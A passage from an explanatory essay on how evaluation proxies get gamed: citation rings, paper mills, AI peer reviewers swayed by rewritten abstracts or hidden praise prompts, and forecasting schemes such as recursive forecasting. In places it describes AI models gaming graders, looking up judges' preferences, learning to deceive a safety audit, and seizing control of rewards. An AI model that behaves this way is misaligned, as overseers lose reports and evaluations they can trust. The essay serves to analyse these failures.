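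*Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2019) followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014. Self-citation increased most among assistant and associate professors and among less cited scientists, who had the most to gain from the rule. This is better evidence of gaming than the national trend, because a general change in citation habits would have affected full professors too. However, *The practice of self-citations* (Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2020) found a convincing link to the reform in only 10 of the 24 disciplines it studied.

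If the whole four-point excess comes from gaming, about one in every 25 citations to Italian research is gamed. That makes little difference when comparing countries, but it could lift a candidate who is just below a threshold over it.

### Rings, purchases and paper mills

Evaluators can easily filter out self-citations, so some people arrange for others to cite them. Similar arrangements between journals can raise a journal's impact factor, which is the average number of citations in one year to its papers from the previous two years. *The Emergence of a Citation Cartel* (Davis, 2012) describes a review article in *Medical Science Monitor* with 490 references, 445 of them to papers in *Cell Transplantation*. All 445 papers had appeared in the two years that counted towards *Cell Transplantation*'s next impact factor. Three of the review's four authors were on the editorial board of *Cell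 Transplantation*.

Citation rings are most effective in fields where researchers cite few papers, because a small group can then outrank everyone else. The data company Clarivate left mathematics out of its 2023 list of highly cited researchers for this reason. *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university with the most top-ranked mathematicians on an earlier list is in Taiwan and does not teach mathematics as a subject.

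People can also buy citations. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, invented a scientist and paid a seller $300 for 50 citations, which appeared on the scientist's Google Scholar profile. They also had a chatbot write 20 papers that all cited each other and posted them on preprint servers, where authors publish without peer review. This gave the invented scientist 20 × 19 = 380 citations and an h-index of 19, though a committee that looked at the papers would have quickly spotted the scheme.

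Paper mills are businesses that sell authorship of papers, which are often fabricated. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, estimated that the number of suspected mill papers doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of papers doubles every 15 years. They also traced some of the problem to people inside journals. At *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors had handled 1.3% of all papers but about 30% of the papers later retracted.

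The number of paper mill papers is uncertain. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of retracted mill papers and ran it on about 2.6 million cancer papers published since 1999. It flagged roughly 260,000, or a tenth. Many of these flags could be errors. If the classifier wrongly flags 4% of honest papers, about 100,000 of the flags are false alarms. The remaining 160,000 would still be far more than the number of cancer papers that journals have retracted.

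### Review scores once software writes the reviews

Review scores were once harder to game than citations because an author got only a few reviews per submission and waited months for them. AI-written reviews are quickly changing this. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the detection company Pangram that classed 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, as entirely AI-generated and only 43% as entirely human. Such detectors make mistakes, but some AI reviewing is official. The AI conference AAAI has added AI-written reviews to its first stage of reviewing.

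The crudest attack is hidden text that instructs an AI reviewer to praise a paper, and conferences already reject papers for it. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing only a paper's presentation, which no conference forbids, could raise its score. An AI agent revised over 500 unpublished preprints with middling scores, but was not allowed to change the methods, experiments, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. After each revision, an AI reviewer following ICLR's official guidelines scored the paper out of 10, and the agent used the feedback to try again, for up to eight rounds.

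| AI reviewer | Average before | Average after | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain was 1.21 points, and little of it came from luck in choosing the highest-scoring version. Sonnet 4, the least consistent reviewer, typically varied by 0.28 points between reviews of the same paper. With that much variation and three reviews per version, picking the highest average among eight versions would add only about 0.2 points by chance.

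Changing how a paper described itself, for instance how it compared its contribution with earlier work, helped more than polishing the prose. The strengths the AI reviewers listed became more favourable in 86.1% of rounds, but their criticisms became harsher in 31.6%. One reviewer had objected that a paper used only two data sets. The revised paper used the same two but called them "complementary data regimes". The reviewer then listed this as a strength, and the score rose from 3 to 6.

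Some of the gain may be deserved, since explaining a contribution clearly makes a paper better. But some of the edits removed authors' frank admissions of weakness, which makes a paper less useful to readers. This is an example of Campbell's second law, that rewarding an indicator corrupts the activity it monitors.

Scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 when the reviewer's objections concerned real gaps in the experiments. Yang and colleagues also ran the AI reviewers on 64 real ICLR submissions. Papers that the conference had rejected averaged 5.14 from Sonnet 4 and 5.37 from Sonnet 4.5, about the same as the revised preprints. GPT-5-mini gave the revised preprints an average of 6.03, compared with 5.26 for rejected submissions and 6.43 for accepted ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers differ, but it suggests that the edits would get many weak papers past an initial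 screen and fewer of them into the conference.

Li and colleagues tested whether changing only a paper's abstract, about 3.5% of the text, could raise its scores from two AI reviewers, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini. They used 80 rejected conference submissions, half of them AI-generated, and 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*. Some of the new abstracts kept the original meaning, some were fresh summaries, and some exaggerated. With the best of the three kinds of abstract, about 38% of the rejected papers got a statistically significant score increase across eight reviews. If the edits had no effect and each kind had a 5% chance of a false positive, at most about 14% would have. The average increase was 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT, but these averages cover only the successes, so they can't be compared with the 1.21 points in the other study.

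The results for *Nature Communications* were weaker. A new abstract significantly raised Gemini's scores for 20% of those papers and GPT's for 5%. The GPT figure is one paper out of 20, the number expected by chance from a test with a 5% false positive rate. These papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller share of the text.

For papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, the success rate was over 50%. Part of that could be regression to the mean, since a very low first score is often an unlucky one. It seems harder to dismiss the fact that ratings for soundness and contribution increased more than ratings for presentation, although only the presentation had changed.

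None of the five AI reviewers in these studies is among the strongest models of late 2026, and newer models may be harder to game. But an abstract written to score well with one model often scored well with another too, so an author doesn't need to know which model a journal uses.

### Whether human reviewers do better

Presentation affects human readers too. In the closest parallel, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues gave 300 clinicians an abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant. They randomly assigned half to a version with spin, meaning wording that made the treatment sound more successful, and half to a neutral report of the same results. On a scale from 0 to 10, the clinicians who read the spin rated the treatment 0.7 points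 more beneficial. They also rated the trial as slightly less rigorous, whereas the AI reviewers rated the science itself as sounder.

Irrelevant mathematics can also impress people. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed two research abstracts to 200 people with postgraduate degrees and added a meaningless equation to one. Readers with degrees in the humanities and social sciences tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher. Those with degrees in mathematics, natural science, technology and medicine did not, which suggests that expertise offers some protection.

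An author's name may sway reviewers more than any wording. In *Nobel and novice: Author prominence affects peer review*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague to several hundred reviewers. 65% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw only the junior author's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 23% when they saw the laureate's name. That gap is larger than most of the effects people worry about in AI reviewers, although conferences can remove it by hiding names.

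Human and software reviewers share this weakness, and it is hard to say which is more vulnerable because no study here gives both the same edited papers. But the weakness is easier to exploit in software. With the method Li and colleagues used, an author can test 20 versions of an abstract, with six reviews each, for about a dollar and in about five minutes. No author could get 120 human reviews of one abstract. Averaging reviews also gives less protection with software than with human reviewers, because three reviews by the same model share most of their mistakes.

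### Judging research that nobody has done yet

Funders must choose between proposals before there are any results to check or citations to count. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can match experts' choices between proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored one at least two points higher than the other.

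Before any discussion, the experts agreed with each other on 53% of comparisons between proposals, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements they felt strongly confident about. On the 92 selected pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate it at 77%. In 17% of disagreements, one expert had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and practicality, where there may be no right answer.

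The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. With only 92 pairs, if 19 people answered by tossing coins, the best would be expected to score about 60% and the worst about 40%. So the spread of scores is no evidence that any of the models can do the task. The best argument that Fable 5 has some ability is that its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model tested this way improved in both formats.

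Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues gave the models examples of past judgements, some began to look up which techniques particular researchers liked. This is a small case of gaming, because it can raise a model's agreement with the experts without improving its judgement of research.

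A LessWrong commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that both the people and the models had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to review fifteen proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each. The test also includes no data on which proposals would have led to good research. It measures agreement with ten people, so a model with better judgement would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

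Other tests of AI judgement also use proxies. *TastyBench* found that models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would collect citations, but it suggests that citations are a flawed measure of good judgement. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reviewers' comments to label 1,099 real research proposals for methodological soundness. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about experiments, also uses human experts as the standard.

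### Evidence that the measures still carry information

The measures still have some value. The two NeurIPS committees agreed more often than they would have by choosing papers at random. The AI reviewers' scores for ordinary ICLR submissions correlated at about 0.6 with the average human score. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that a review score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications from the grant, even among applicants with similar track records.

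Averages over many papers are more reliable than figures for single papers. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF* (Traag and Waltman, 2019) compared citations with the verdicts of the expert panels that assess British universities. For whole institutions, the two agreed quite well in physics, clinical medicine and public health.

But most of this evidence only compares one proxy with another. If reviewers and the people citing papers both favour famous authors, review scores will predict citations whether or not famous authors do better work. A more convincing test would use an outcome that nobody had reason to manipulate. A funder could draw papers at random from before and after a rule change such as Italy's, pay independent teams to replicate them, and see whether candidates with high scores produced more reliable work than candidates with low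 ones. If they did, and the gap was as large after the change as before, the indicators would still be useful despite the gaming. If the gap had closed, the indicators would no longer identify the candidates who did more reliable work, which would be a greater harm than the extra self-citations.

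## Forecasts scored by a later judgement

A funder who cannot observe a paper's quality can ask a trusted expert to study it carefully. This is slow, so one expert can cover only a few papers. Other people can forecast what the expert would conclude about the rest. The expert's verdict then serves as the proxy for quality, and the forecasts can be only as good as that verdict.

### How prediction-augmented evaluation works

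Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting software, set out this idea in 2018 and called it prediction-augmented evaluation. Gooen's example is Samantha, an imaginary reviewer who rates research papers from 1 to 10 by a long procedure that many people trust. The process has four steps:

1. The organiser lists 100 papers.
2. Over a month, forecasters predict the rating Samantha would give each paper, as a probability distribution over the possible ratings.
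3. The organiser draws 10 papers at random, and Samantha reviews them.
4. The organiser scores the forecasters on those 10 papers and uses their combined forecasts as ratings for the other 90.

Forecasters don't know which papers Samantha will review, so they have a reason to work on all of them. After several rounds, the organiser can see who predicts Samantha well and give their forecasts more weight. Samantha can also be more thorough. Gooen suggests that a reviewer who normally spends four hours on a paper might spend 40.

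The method saves Samantha time but doesn't reduce what the organiser must pay forecasters. Suppose an hour of research on a paper improves a forecast enough to earn $20 if Samantha reviews that paper. With a 10% chance of review, the hour earns $2 on average. To restore the incentive, the organiser must pay ten times as much on the reviewed papers, which costs the same as paying the original amount on all 100.

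Gooen also considered letting the evaluator choose which forecasts to challenge. She would then spend her time on the most doubtful ones, but forecasters might neglect any item they did not expect her to pick.

The evaluator also has to deliver a verdict. Gooen preferred organisations to individuals as evaluators, because a person may well drop out over several years. Shorter projects can fail too. Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) asked people to forecast one researcher's later "informed prediction" about the computing power behind the largest AI training run before 2030. The question had 23 forecasters and was due to resolve within four weeks, but it resolved as "Ambiguous", so they got no verdict.

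### A trial on historical claims

Elizabeth Van Nostrand is an independent researcher who judges how far to trust a book by checking a sample of its claims. She had been experimenting with prediction markets on these checks (Aceso Under Glass, *Forecasting Epistemic Spot Checks*, 2019). *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a larger trial on the forecasting platform Foretold.

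Van Nostrand chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of European industrialisation, and added one about the book's overall reliability. One claim was that the law in pre-industrial Britain favoured industrialisation more than continental law did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded an initial estimate of how likely it was to be true. She gave each estimate as a distribution because she was unsure what probability she would settle on after more research.

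Nineteen forecasters then predicted what Van Nostrand would say about each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. They came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Each forecaster received a fixed fee, plus a bonus for beating the group's combined forecast. Van Nostrand then spent six hours researching eight of the ten claims, chosen at random.

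The organisers later ran a simpler version with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The crowdworkers earned about $15 an hour, and the top three each received a $35 bonus.

The first group's combined forecast had an average logarithmic score of about 0.5, where lower is better. The crowdworkers' combined forecast and Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates both averaged about 4. With base-2 logarithms, giving a 70% probability to an event that happens scores 0.5, and giving it about 6% scores 4.

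The first group clearly did better than her initial estimates, but those were easy to beat. They were three-minute guesses, which can easily be overconfident, and the logarithmic score penalises overconfidence. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. The organisers suggested that these may have helped mainly by adding uncertainty, though the first forecaster on most claims was also one of the best. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a companion post, notes that mixing in a flat distribution, which contains no information about history, would have improved the forecasts further.

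The comparison between the two groups is even weaker, because the crowdworkers put in less effort and did not know who would judge the claims. The 95% confidence intervals also overlapped for most of the trial. Forecasts from two earlier, smaller trial runs, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts poorly.

The organisers estimated that a combined forecast from the first group cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Each dollar spent on these forecasters reduced uncertainty by about 72% as much as a dollar spent on her, so they supplied roughly 86% of the improvement that her own research did (0.72 × 1.2). That could be worthwhile if the evaluator has no more time available, or if her time costs much more than the forecasters'. The crowdworkers made things worse on this measure, because their average answers were further from her verdicts than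 her initial estimates were.

All these figures treat Van Nostrand's verdict as the truth. A commenter on the companion post pointed out that if she and the forecasters shared a mistaken belief, the calculation counted it as accuracy. Such shared mistakes are more likely for the first group, who moved in similar circles to hers. To test her reliability, Van Nostrand researched two of the claims for three more hours each, and reassessed the other six from her notes a week later. The organisers found her highly consistent, but she would also be consistent if she had a stable bias.

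### What the score rewards

Suppose a forecaster believes that a claim has a probability of 0.8 but expects the evaluator to say 0.6. If the score is the squared difference between the report r and the verdict v, its expected value is

E[(r − v)²] = (r − E[v])² + var(v).

This has the same form as the earlier Brier score result, with the verdict in place of the outcome. The forecaster's best report is the expected verdict, 0.6. Reporting 0.8 would worsen the expected score by 0.2² = 0.04. The penalty is the same if the evaluator answers only yes or no and the forecaster expects a yes with probability 0.6.

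The forecaster might expect 0.6 because the evaluator has a bias, such as a known distrust of economic historians. Forecasters gain by learning about such a bias and adjusting their forecasts to fit it. A commenter on the companion post added that forecasters gain nothing by telling the evaluator about the bias, whereas an ordinary employer can reward an employee for useful criticism.

An unbiased evaluator can produce the same gap by missing evidence. Suppose the forecaster has read an obscure document that supports the claim. The evaluator will assign the claim a probability of 0.8 if they find the document and 0.4 if they don't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected verdict is again 0.6.

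Forecasters do best by reporting what they believe when the evaluator is unbiased and will know everything they know. The scheme is therefore best at rewarding evidence that most forecasters have missed but the evaluator will find. Forecasters have reason to ignore evidence that the evaluator is unlikely to find, and evidence that everyone has already seen gives nobody an advantage.

A forecaster who reports 0.6 is answering honestly, because the organiser asked what the evaluator would say. The harm comes when someone reads the answer as the probability that the claim is true. The trial's organisers suggested also asking forecasters for their own beliefs, and listening to people who predict the evaluator well but disagree with her. This could reveal that the forecaster's own belief is 0.8, but the score would give forecasters no reason to answer the second question carefully. People can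 also understand an evaluator perfectly and disagree with her out of loyalty to a political or social group.

Ought's *Competition* shows how forecasting a judge's verdict can differ from studying the question being judged. In 2020 Ought, a research organisation, asked people to predict how the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah would revise his forecast of when most researchers working on artificial general intelligence would agree with certain safety concerns. One entrant assumed that Shah would stay close to his initial estimate, then estimated the likely changes from the number of comments on each side and their upvotes. This is a sensible way to predict Shah's revision, but it doesn't require an opinion about when researchers will agree with the concerns.

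### Influencing the evaluator

Forecasters may also try to change the verdict. Ought encouraged this by giving one $200 prize for a comment that changed Shah's thinking and another for the best prediction of his revised forecast. Shah's probability that a majority already agreed rose from 0.1% to 3%. Gooen hoped that forecasters' summaries would save an evaluator time and improve her judgement, but warned that they could also bias her.

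A score for accuracy rewards making the verdict predictable, whether the evaluator ends up better or worse informed. In the example of the obscure document, the verdict is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, so even the best forecast, 0.6, has an expected penalty of 0.04. A forecaster who sends the document to the evaluator can forecast 0.8 with no penalty. One who could keep the evaluator from finding it could forecast 0.4, also with no penalty.

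Paying forecasters to beat the crowd, as in the Van Nostrand trial, gives them a reason to keep useful documents private or reveal them only after forecasting closes, because sharing a document early also helps their rivals. Several forecasters in the trial wrote detailed comments anyway, possibly because they knew Van Nostrand would see them.

The organisers tried to limit the forecasters' influence on Van Nostrand by removing probabilities and opinions from their comments before she read them. She saw the full versions only after reaching a verdict, and never changed her mind. But the forecasters had chosen which facts to show her, so the same selection of evidence could have shaped both the forecasts and the verdicts. The organisers proposed measuring this effect by using questions with known answers and hiding the comments from her.

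Gooen later argued that an evaluator who reads the forecasters' evidence may not need to do much more. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* assumes that forecasters share what they know and are well calibrated, meaning that claims they call 60% likely are true about 60% of the time. Suppose their combined forecast is 0.6, and further research would lead the evaluator to either 0.3 or 0.9. These results must be equally likely, because their average has to be 0.6. The research therefore does not change the forecasters' best forecast, but it makes their scores depend more on luck. On this view, the evaluator can save money by checking only that the forecasts were calibrated and sensibly combined.

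The argument takes the forecasters' information as given, but the evaluator's plans affect how much information forecasters gather. Suppose nobody has done research and everyone reports 0.5. An evaluator who only reads the forecasts will also say 0.5, so everyone gets a perfect score. Suppose one forecaster then does some research and finds that the answer should be 0.9. If they report 0.9 but keep the evidence private, they get a penalty of 0.16. If the evaluator would find the same evidence, they would get a perfect score and everyone else would get the penalty. Independent research by the evaluator therefore gives forecasters a reason to do their own.

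Gooen accepts that organisers can't take calibration for granted, and says the evaluator should get roughly all the information the forecasters had. Forecasters will keep working only if they also expect the evaluator to find information they could have found but didn't. An organiser could create this expectation by having the evaluator thoroughly research a few randomly chosen items, as in Gooen's original design.

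### Short-term questions in place of distant ones

An organiser who distrusts any evaluator can instead score forecasts against an earlier event. Tereick's *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts* is about how to choose a question S that will resolve soon and is informative about a distant question L. In Tereick's example, L is whether an AI will be superhuman at a broad range of cognitive tasks by some distant year, and S is whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad before then. The example predates 2025, when AI models first reached the gold-medal standard.

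A perfect short-term question would always have the same answer as the long-term one. Sensitivity and specificity measure how close a question comes to this. Sensitivity is the probability that the short-term event S happens given that the long-term event L will happen, and specificity is the probability that S does not happen given that L won't. It is easy to make only one of them high. For example, an organiser could ask whether AI will have the same superhuman abilities by next year. If abilities are never lost, this question has perfect specificity, but its sensitivity is low because the answer will probably be no even if AI gains those abilities later.

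Tereick suggests that specialists should write the short-term questions and forecasters should supply the probabilities. A specialist can think of possible developments that an outsider would never consider, while a good forecaster may be better at estimating their chances. Suppose forecasters think that

- S has a probability of 0.5,
- L has a probability of 0.6 if S happens, and
- L has a probability of 0.1 if S does not happen.

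The overall probability of L is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Sensitivity is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%, and specificity is 0.45/0.65, or about 69%.

The same numbers show how much the answer to S would help. Before S resolves, the best forecast of L has an expected Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Afterwards, the expected score is

0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.165.

The question's value is the difference, 0.0625. Tereick does the calculation with the logarithmic score and proposes paying question-writers according to the result. The organiser can pay them immediately because the calculation needs only forecasts.

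Another option is to pay for reducing disagreement. The organiser measures how much forecasters disagree about L, waits for S to resolve, and then measures how much they disagree in the forecasts of L they had already made conditional on that result. This avoids having to choose a way of combining the forecasts, but delays payment until S resolves. Tereick conjectured that this would be equivalent to paying for the value of information, but found that it isn't.

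A question-writer who could also influence the forecasts could game the first payment. If the forecasters said 0.9 and 0 instead of 0.6 and 0.1, the question would appear to be worth 0.2025, more than three times as much. This is another reason to keep the two jobs separate.

Forecasters also need a reason to be honest. The organiser can score their forecasts of S as usual, but not their forecasts of L given S, because L is still far off. Tereick proposes adapting a "truth serum", a form of peer prediction. For each forecaster, the organiser draws two others at random and notes whose forecast of S was closer to the forecaster's own. If that person's forecast of L given S was not also the closer one, the organiser penalises the forecaster.

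For example, suppose a forecaster says 0.5 for S and 0.6 for L given S. The first of the two others says 0.55 and 0.3, and the second says 0.8 and 0.65. The first is closer to the forecaster on S, but the second is closer on L given S, so the forecaster pays. The method assumes that the same underlying facts influence S, L and what forecasters privately know. In the AI example, these might be the physical limits on computing. The method may fail if people's knowledge of S comes mostly from passing events, such as office politics at one company.

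People can also influence the outcome of a short-term question. A company that wanted to appear close to superhuman AI could train a model for the Olympiad, which would make S more likely without making L more likely. The organiser also has to decide what to infer about a forecaster from good forecasts of S. Judging by the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, such forecasts may do little to settle disagreements about L. Tereick described the proposal as a collection of ideas and reported no trial of it.

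### Predicting one's own next forecast

In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes a chain of forecasts in which each is a prediction of the forecaster's own next one. Only the last forecast is scored against the actual outcome. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the proposal in April 2026, and Arun credits most of the ideas to a colleague named Alex.

The proposal applies to AI models that care only about rewards they will receive soon after answering. Arun imagines a model called Requiem in 2032. During training, its developers could check forecasts only against events that happened within about a month. For more distant questions, another model graded Requiem's answers immediately. Requiem therefore forecasts a month ahead very well. Its forecast of an election three months away has polished reasoning but is less accurate than it could be, because training rewarded Requiem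 for impressing the grading model.

Recursive forecasting splits those three months into one-month steps. The table adds invented probabilities that a particular candidate will win, scored by squared error.

| Date | Forecast | What the model is predicting | Later value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.55 | Its September forecast | 0.60 | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | 0.60 | Its October forecast | 0.70 | 0.01 |
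| 7 October | 0.70 | The election result | 1 (a win) | 0.09 |

Working backwards shows why the August forecast should still be about the election. In October the model does best by reporting its true probability that the candidate will win. In September it does best by reporting the average of the probabilities it might hold in October. For a consistent forecaster, that average equals the probability it holds already. For instance, if good polls would raise its forecast to 0.8, bad polls would lower it to 0.4, and each is equally likely, its forecast now should be 0.6. If it expected to average 0.7 next month, it would already have reason to say 0.7. In symbols, if p₁ is the model's probability now and p₂ its probability after learning more, then

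E[p₂ | what it knows now] = p₁.

The same reasoning applies in August, so at each date the model's best report is its current probability of a win, even though the reward arrives within a month.

The chain also leaves the total expected penalty unchanged. For a consistent forecaster, changes in successive forecasts are uncorrelated, so the expected squared changes add up to the expected Brier score of the first forecast. A forecast of 0.55 in August has an expected Brier score of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 against the election result, and the three monthly scores have the same expected total.

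Computer scientists have long used a similar idea to train AI systems. In temporal difference learning, a system estimates the value of its current situation, sees what happens next, and moves the old estimate towards the new one. The rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the estimate for the current situation, V(s′) is the estimate for the next one, and r is any reward received in between. α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. In the election example, r is zero until the result and γ is 1, so the correction depends only on the difference between successive forecasts. With α = 0.1, a September forecast of 0.60 would move the August estimate from 0.55 to 0.555.

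Temporal difference learning makes a system better at estimating, while Arun wants a model that already forecasts well to have a reason to use that ability. The developers would explain the scoring to the model, including why honest forecasting is its best strategy, so the method might work even before any training.

### Where the chain can break

Small biases can accumulate along the chain. Suppose a model trades a slightly worse score for a more optimistic answer, as if a report of r earned a bonus of 0.04r. Its best report under squared error is then 0.02 above the expected next forecast. The October forecast is 0.02 too high, the September forecast is 0.04 too high, and the August forecast is 0.06 too high. With twelve monthly steps, the first forecast would be 0.24 too high. Arun notes that the bias grows in proportion to the number of steps under the Brier score but exponentially under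 the logarithmic score.

A model's inability to predict elections does not accumulate like this, because it affects only the final forecast and the model's earlier forecasts allow for it. Training can also reduce accumulating biases, since forecasts that drift in one direction produce an error at every step. But detecting a small drift may take many questions. If forecasts typically change by 0.1 between steps, an average drift of 0.02 would reach two standard errors only after about a hundred independent questions.

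The chain also depends on the final measurement, because without it the model could give any set of answers that agreed with each other. A flaw in that measurement affects every earlier step. Arun gives the example of a model that forecasts which method will best detect misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend. If the developers judge the methods on artificial test cases, the model should recommend whichever method will do best on those cases, even if that method would miss real misalignment.

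People or AI systems could also tamper with the measurement or take control of the rewards. This problem is most serious for forecasts of whether AI systems will seize power, because AIs that succeeded could then decide which forecasts to reward. Arun suggests using the method mainly for events that should resolve well before any such takeover, or for early warning signs such as failing safety controls.

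Publishing a forecast can change the event it predicts. Arun describes several AI companies that ask a model whether their competitors will stay cautious over the next six months. The model predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides that it can't afford to slow down alone, so they all speed up and the forecast comes true.

This can happen with any forecasting method, and a proper scoring rule does not prevent it. Suppose a published forecast of r makes the probability of the event 0.1 + 0.8r. The only forecast that matches the probability it creates is 0.5, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 1 creates a probability of 0.9 and has an expected score of

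0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (1 − 0)² = 0.1.

A forecast of 0 makes the event's probability 0.1 and has the same expected score as a forecast of 1. These two forecasts have the best expected score, though neither matches the probability it creates. The score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one future over the other, even if one is a race between AI companies and the other is caution.

Organisers can avoid some of this by keeping forecasts secret until the event is over, but then nobody can use them to make decisions. They can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, although that makes the question counterfactual and harder to score. A third option is to build models that ignore how their predictions affect people. Arun mentions versions of the last two remedies, but warns that they have their own problems and would need changes to work with recursive forecasting. The difficulty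 grows if the model acts in the world between forecasts, because it can then help make its predictions come true.

Developers might also use the forecasts to train a second AI, for example by rewarding it when the forecaster predicts that it will pass a future safety audit. The second AI would then have a reason to learn to deceive the audit, which would make the forecasts much less reliable as a guide to its safety.

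Finally, the model has to believe that the scoring will happen. If it suspects that it is in a test and that accuracy won't be rewarded later, it has reason to return to answers that merely look good. Developers could build credibility by keeping their promises to models over time. They may not need to score every forecast, since Arun thinks the method could work almost as well if the model expects a reward only some of the time.

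One reader questioned whether the method would make AI safer. Models that care only about the near future are attractive partly because they do not make long-term plans, but the chain uses them to build a system that looks further ahead. The objection is weaker if the system only makes forecasts than if it also chooses actions.

Recursive forecasting is still a proposal, and Arun reports no experiment. Another reader suggested training models on events that happened between the end of their training data and the present, so that developers could check long-range forecasts immediately. Researchers could also use these events for a first test of recursive forecasting, by giving a model the news month by month and comparing the accuracy of its chained and direct forecasts. To test whether the chain changes a model's incentives, they would also need a model known to do worse when nobody can check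 its answers soon.

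## Crowd and market prices as a stand-in for the outcome

Forecasting platforms can use the crowd's current forecast as a stand-in for the answer to an open question, or the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. If the bet costs 30 cents, traders collectively give the event a probability of about 30%. An organiser can score a new forecast against either number the same day, without paying an evaluator or finding a suitable short-term question.

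*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) sets out when forecasters scored against a stand-in for the outcome still do best by reporting honestly. One of its examples is a US presidential election. All 50 states vote on the same day, so an organiser who wants to give more weight to the better forecasters can't use early state results to identify them. Another example is an intelligence agency that has to decide whom to hire before the candidates' forecasts resolve.

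### When a crowd forecast is good enough

Suppose an event has probability p, a forecaster reports f, and the organiser charges a penalty of (f − q)², where q is the crowd's forecast. The value of q depends partly on chance, such as who happened to answer and what they had read. As with an evaluator's verdict, the best report is the average value of q. If that average equals p, the expected penalty is

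E[(f − q)²] = (f − p)² + var(q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f = p. The crowd never has to be exactly right, as long as its errors average out to zero. The ordinary Brier score is the special case in which q is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that the squared penalty is strictly proper if and only if, for every possible p, the average value of q is p. They also assumed that the forecaster knows nothing about the value q will take on this occasion. Since nobody knows p, in practice the condition has to hold for the forecaster's own beliefs. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.3 must also expect the crowd to average 0.3.

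Scoring forecasts against a crowd that meets the condition can be better than scoring them against the outcome, because the crowd is less noisy. If p is 0.3 and the crowd's forecast q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, q has a variance of 0.01, while the outcome has a variance of 0.21. An organiser comparing two forecasters would need about 21 resolved questions of this kind to match the precision of one question scored against the crowd.

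### Picking out good forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Good Judgment Project, which collected geopolitical forecasts for the US intelligence community. They used 98 questions from 2013–14 and 426 forecasters.

They did not use the plain average of the forecasts, because averages tend to be too cautious. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal chances, and two people each see a different flip land heads. Each should give the next flip a 0.68 chance of heads. Their two flips together justify 0.76, but the average of their forecasts is still 0.68. Witkowski and colleagues therefore pushed each average m away from 0.5, using

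q = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²),

which turns 0.7 into about 0.84.

They then took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, they used the real outcomes of 30 questions to decide who was better. They then scored both forecasters against the crowd on up to 30 other questions and checked whether this picked the same person.

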